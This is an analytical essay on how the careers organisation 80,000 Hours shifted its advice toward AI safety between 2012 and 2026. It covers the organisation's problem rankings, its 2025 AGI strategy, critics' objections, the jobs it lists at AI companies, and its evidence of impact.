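| Year | Capital | Members | Yearly income from capital | Cost of employing 30% of members | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $10 billion | 2,500 | $200 million | $75 million | $125 million |
| 2021 | $50 billion | 7,500 | $1 billion | $225 million | $775 million |

Todd warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value. Judging by his figures, FTX accounted for about $18 billion of the total, all of which disappeared when the company collapsed the next year. Without it, the surplus in his example falls to $415 million, still more than three times the 2015 figure, before counting any losses by other donors. But the general appeal for talent did not return with this money. Todd now thought the scarcest people were those who could find good ways to spend very large sums, run big projects or evaluate grants, and few new graduates could do any of that.

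## How the advice came to centre on AI safety, 2012 to 2026

By 2021, 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem for five years, but its interest in existential risks, which threaten to end civilisation or ruin its future for good, goes back further. In the 2022 conversation that 80,000 Hours recorded, Todd recalled that one reason for starting the organisation was "to have an org that would focus on existential risk". Giving What We Can was not going to put these risks first, although its members could donate to reduce them. Todd says that by 2012 he, Niel Bowerman (now the chief executive) and a few others were keen to act on them, while other people in the movement argued heatedly for global health or animals.

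So the later focus on AI was not a complete reversal, but few outsiders could have predicted it, because the launch campaign was about bankers and aid workers. Todd was also looking back after these risks had become the organisation's main concern, which may have made the early interest seem larger than it was.

### How AI reached the top of the list

80,000 Hours looks for problems that are large, neglected and solvable, criteria that effective altruists usually call importance, neglectedness and tractability. In February 2017, it defined tractability as the percentage of a problem that would be solved by doubling the resources that go into it. This might be 10% or more for an easy problem and 1% for a hard one.

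An invented example shows why neglect counts for so much. Suppose 100,000 people work on one problem and 1,000 on another, and doubling the workforce would solve 10% of the first but only 1% of the second. If progress is proportional to the number of people added, one more person would solve 0.0001% of the first problem or 0.001% of the second. That person would achieve ten times as much on the second problem even though it is ten times as hard, and the advantage grows if the second problem is also larger. The figure of 1,000 is realistic for AI. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, part of 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend and keeping them in check if they don't.

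In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, an extract from his 2026 book, Todd explains where this reasoning led. In 2009 the focus moved from poverty in rich countries to the world's poorest 800 million people, who earn about $1,000 a year. It then moved to factory farming, because the campaign against it receives only about $400 million a year in donations, and later to future generations. If Earth stays habitable for 100 million years and each century brings one generation, a million generations are still to come. A war that killed everyone would then be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also prevent all those later lives. 80,000 Hours first wrote about catastrophic pandemics in 2014. It put AI first in 2016, the year a neural network mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected.

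In the 2016 scores, every two points stood for a factor of ten, according to the reference entry *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. AI was rated over a thousand times as promising as health in poor countries, the lowest of ten areas, a lead of more than six points.

Nobody had measured those points. Rachel Sadoff, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, wrote that the ranking reinforced criticism of the movement by putting "a hypothetical disaster" ahead of existing suffering that people know how to relieve. She is right that the evidence differs in kind. GiveWell can name charities that save a child's life for about $3,000, but nobody can give a comparable price for reducing the risk from AI. If doubling the work on AI would solve only a hundredth as much of the problem as 80,000 Hours assumed, AI would lose four points and its thousandfold lead would shrink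 to about tenfold.

But the ranking needn't depend on concern for distant generations. A 1% chance of a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Someone who cares only about people alive today can put AI first if they think the chance is that high and that one more worker could lower it. These are matters of judgement, and in *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a discussion on the EA Forum, a staff member explained that the organisation also adjusts the order using surveys of its staff and outside advisers.

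AI has since taken up more of the list. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) added AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses AI to gain and keep extraordinary power. Because so few people worked on these, the organisation thought an extra person might be even more valuable there than on the risk of AI itself taking over. The list that Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted in January began with power-seeking AI, extreme power concentration and engineered pandemics, and ended with global health and climate change. 80,000 Hours still considers the problems at the bottom far more pressing than what most people work on.

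### The strategic shift of 2025

For nine years, 80,000 Hours treated AI as its top problem while also giving plenty of advice about other problems. In March 2025, it announced that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. Its article *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* argues that AGI may come soon, that people can still influence it because laws and norms are not yet in place, and that the organisation can help more of them do so. The article also acknowledges that the organisation had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well alongside everything else.

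In the EA Forum version of the announcement, 80,000 Hours calls it plausible that AI companies will develop AGI "by 2030". The website version said the same until January 2026 and now says "within the next decade", but the organisation did not change its strategy when it revised the forecast. In a footnote, it explains that it still finds 2030 plausible but thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and gives neither period more than a 50% chance.

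New articles changed the most, because writing about other topics, such as malaria, takes time away from writing about AI. 80,000 Hours told readers not to expect new articles unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. It judges new work by asking "How much does this work help make AI go better?", so an article about engineered pandemics can still qualify.

Advisers already favoured people interested in AI. According to the organisation's review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours raised its bar for applicants, which cut advising calls by about 20%, and began to approach people who could soon contribute to AI safety. The job board still covers other causes, since adding a listing takes little effort, but it gives more prominence to jobs that help with AGI. For global health, climate change and animal welfare, it relies more on outside evaluators and may miss less established employers.

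80,000 Hours kept its old articles and podcast episodes online but promoted them less, and the career guide remained a central part of the site. In September 2026, the menu on its page *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* listed nine career paths focused on AI and eight others, including earning to give.

### What critics feared losing

A commenter called Rocky replied to the Forum announcement that the new direction was valuable but that a separate organisation should pursue it. Rocky thought 80,000 Hours had become very hard to replace as an adviser on many causes because it had spent thirteen years building trust, name recognition and search rankings. Rocky added that if transformative AI was only five years away, the world needed experts on nuclear war and pandemics to do their best work immediately, whether or not those experts believed the forecast.

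A staff member replied that the team had considered a separate website and might still build one. Another had suggested the name "10,000 Hours". But the team mainly had to decide what to do with its existing staff and site, and the site didn't convey how urgent they thought AI was. They had also said for years that AI was their top problem, so they saw the change as less of a break with the past than Rocky did.

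This is a good answer to the charge of abandoning neutrality, because an adviser who thinks one problem matters most should say so, but it is less satisfactory for readers who want to work on something else. 80,000 Hours now does little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, so its advice on them will go out of date. The organisation accepted that these areas would become more neglected, and pointed to two other advice groups, Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good. Its chief of staff, Jess Binksmith, suggested that introductory courses offer newcomers several career-coaching services and add more caveats when they send people to 80,000 Hours.

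In *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, BiologyTranslated offers their own case as an example of the people the change might fail to reach. The author, who had not yet started university, had given up a plan to go into clinical medicine in favour of preventing pandemics after finding the site's list of problems. Had the site covered only AI, the author thought, the chance of never joining effective altruism would have been above 50%. The author also complained that 80,000 Hours had not warned outsiders, which would have given groups like Probably Good time to prepare. One commenter replied that the announcement merely codified "what has been long true", and that its bluntness made it easier for young people to form their own opinions.

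The focus on AI could narrow a major route into the effective altruism movement. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important for getting involved, more than named any other factor. The organisation conceded that it might reach fewer of its usual readers, and that this could even reduce its effect on AI, but it hoped to attract people it had previously missed.

80,000 Hours calls the shift a bet and says that factory farming or global health might be better causes if AI stalls or proves less dangerous than the organisation fears. Staff also accepted that slow AI progress would hurt the organisation's reputation, though it would probably be good for the world. In the announcement, they promised to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong but didn't specify any. Changing course would be easier for the organisation, which can rewrite its website in months,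 than for a reader who has trained for AI safety for three years and can use only some of that training elsewhere.

### Jobs at AI companies

Some of the most prominent jobs in AI safety are at the companies trying to build AGI. In July 2024, Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, asked 80,000 Hours to take OpenAI off its job board because he no longer trusted how the company treated safety. Conor Barnes, who runs the board, shared much of this distrust. He replied that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer, and that the board now included only OpenAI's safety and information-security roles.

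Barnes's distinction makes sense for a reader who treats the board as a list of leads, but many readers probably treat it as a set of recommendations, since 80,000 Hours selects the jobs for their impact. In its 2025 announcement, 80,000 Hours gives working at an AI company as an example of a role where someone can do "a large amount of accidental harm". It adds that people in such roles need to stay focused on doing good, but it can't check through a job listing whether an applicant will do so.

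The argument over replaceability is harder to settle for safety jobs at AI companies. If a careful researcher turns down such a job, the company may hire someone less careful. If she accepts, she may prevent an accident, but she may also make the company's products easier to sell and so bring AGI closer. In 2015 the organisation withdrew the idea that harm doesn't matter when someone else would cause it anyway, so it can't defend these jobs only by saying that someone else would take them. The case for taking one depends on what the team does and whether its findings can delay or change a product.

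### Counting changed careers

80,000 Hours has long judged itself by plan changes, the changes in career plans that people attribute to it. In its first years it kept a list of people who said it had influenced them, but Todd admits that these cases had "super messy counterfactuals", so it was hard to say what each person would otherwise have done. He said in 2022 that 2017 was still the best year for plan changes, though it takes a few years to find out how good a year was. Outsiders can't check most of this. While seeking funding to leave its parent charity, 80,000 Hours said that much of its impact data contained personal details or came from analyses it couldn't share.

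The published evidence comes from several sources, including 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025.

| Source | Result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| EA Survey, 2024 | 59% call 80,000 Hours important for getting involved; 34% name it among the largest influences on their ability to do good | Covers people in effective altruism, not everyone who enters AI safety |
| Job board records, 2024 | 142 people known to have found jobs or other positions | Some would have found the position anyway; others go unrecorded |
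| Survey of 91 organisations, published 2026 | About 181 new placements; the board supplied 20.8% of top candidates | Only 45 organisations gave usable answers about candidates |
| Headhunting, first half of 2025 | 15 hires of people the employer was not considering and who had not applied | The employer might have hired someone else |

80,000 Hours thinks the true number of job-board placements could be up to three times the number it knows about. But a placement can add less than one worker. Suppose half of the 142 people placed would have found the same position without the board, and the next-best candidate for each of the other positions would have been 80% as good. The board would then have added the equivalent of 71 × 0.2, or about 14 workers, a tenth of the number placed. That could still be valuable, and it leaves out whatever good the displaced candidates went on to do.

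The headhunting figures come closest to dealing with this problem, because they exclude people who had applied by another route. 80,000 Hours concludes that the 15 jobs would probably have stayed empty without the headhunting, but the criteria show only that the employer would probably have missed these particular candidates.

None of these sources shows how many people work on AI safety because of 80,000 Hours. The EA Survey comes closest to measuring the organisation's reach, but it covers only people who joined the effective altruism movement and stayed long enough to answer. The survey would miss a machine learning researcher who read one article and changed jobs without joining the movement.

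The organisation acts on bad results. It spent $4.8 million on online adverts and YouTube sponsorships between 2023 and mid-2025, found that the adverts weren't attracting promising people as cheaply as it wanted, and cut the budget.

### Five years, 10,000 hours

Todd's book, also called *80,000 Hours*, came out in the United States on 26 May 2026, according to *Your Biggest Lever*, an interview with him on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Two new chapters deal with AI, one on the job market and one on why AI is the most pressing issue.

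The name refers to a whole career, but the advice increasingly concerns the next few years. If the outcome of AI is decided in the next five years, readers have 5 × 2,000 = 10,000 working hours in which to influence it, an eighth of 80,000. Spending the guide's 800 hours on choosing a career would use 8% of them. The 2025 announcement advises readers to check whether their plans fit their own best guess about when AGI will arrive, and to consider work that would have an effect sooner.

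This matters most for training. The table compares starting work now with taking one of two hypothetical courses, a two-year course that doubles a person's productivity and a five-year one that quadruples it. The results are in hours of untrained work.

| Years in which work still counts | Start now | Two-year course | Five-year course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 0 |
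| 10 | 20,000 | 32,000 | 40,000 |
| 40 | 80,000 | 152,000 | 280,000 |

80,000 Hours isn't certain that only five years count, though someone who was should take the short course. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance to five years, 35% to ten and 35% to forty, which fits the footnote about AGI forecasts. The short course is then worth 68,000 hours on average and the long one 112,000, mostly because of the possibility of a full career. The short course is better only if an hour of work in the five-year case is worth more than about 13 times as much as an hour in the other two. That could be true if a few early decisions determine what happens later. A reader who doubts this has good reason to keep training, even if they take short forecasts seriously.

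Many people can't change jobs. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, published on 25 November 2026, long-standing staff member Rob Wiblin (2026) offered them seven projects and asked them to pick one and start that week. The first three are to tell friends, family and colleagues about their concerns, post their views on social media, and write to, call or visit their elected representatives. Wiblin argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already want AI to be developed more carefully but don't yet treat it as a priority. If they did, he thinks, the American government could stop a race to superintelligence fairly easily, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it and the necessary machines come from a handful of factories.

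This is closer to an approach the organisation rejected early on. Todd recalled that the founders had partly thought of 80,000 Hours as a moral campaign, but decided instead to give information to people who already wanted to do good. Wiblin also claims that the public as a whole could probably have more influence than the AI companies, but that is little evidence of what one more letter or post would achieve. Still, an hour a week for five years is only 260 hours, so these projects can achieve far less than a change of career and be worth doing.
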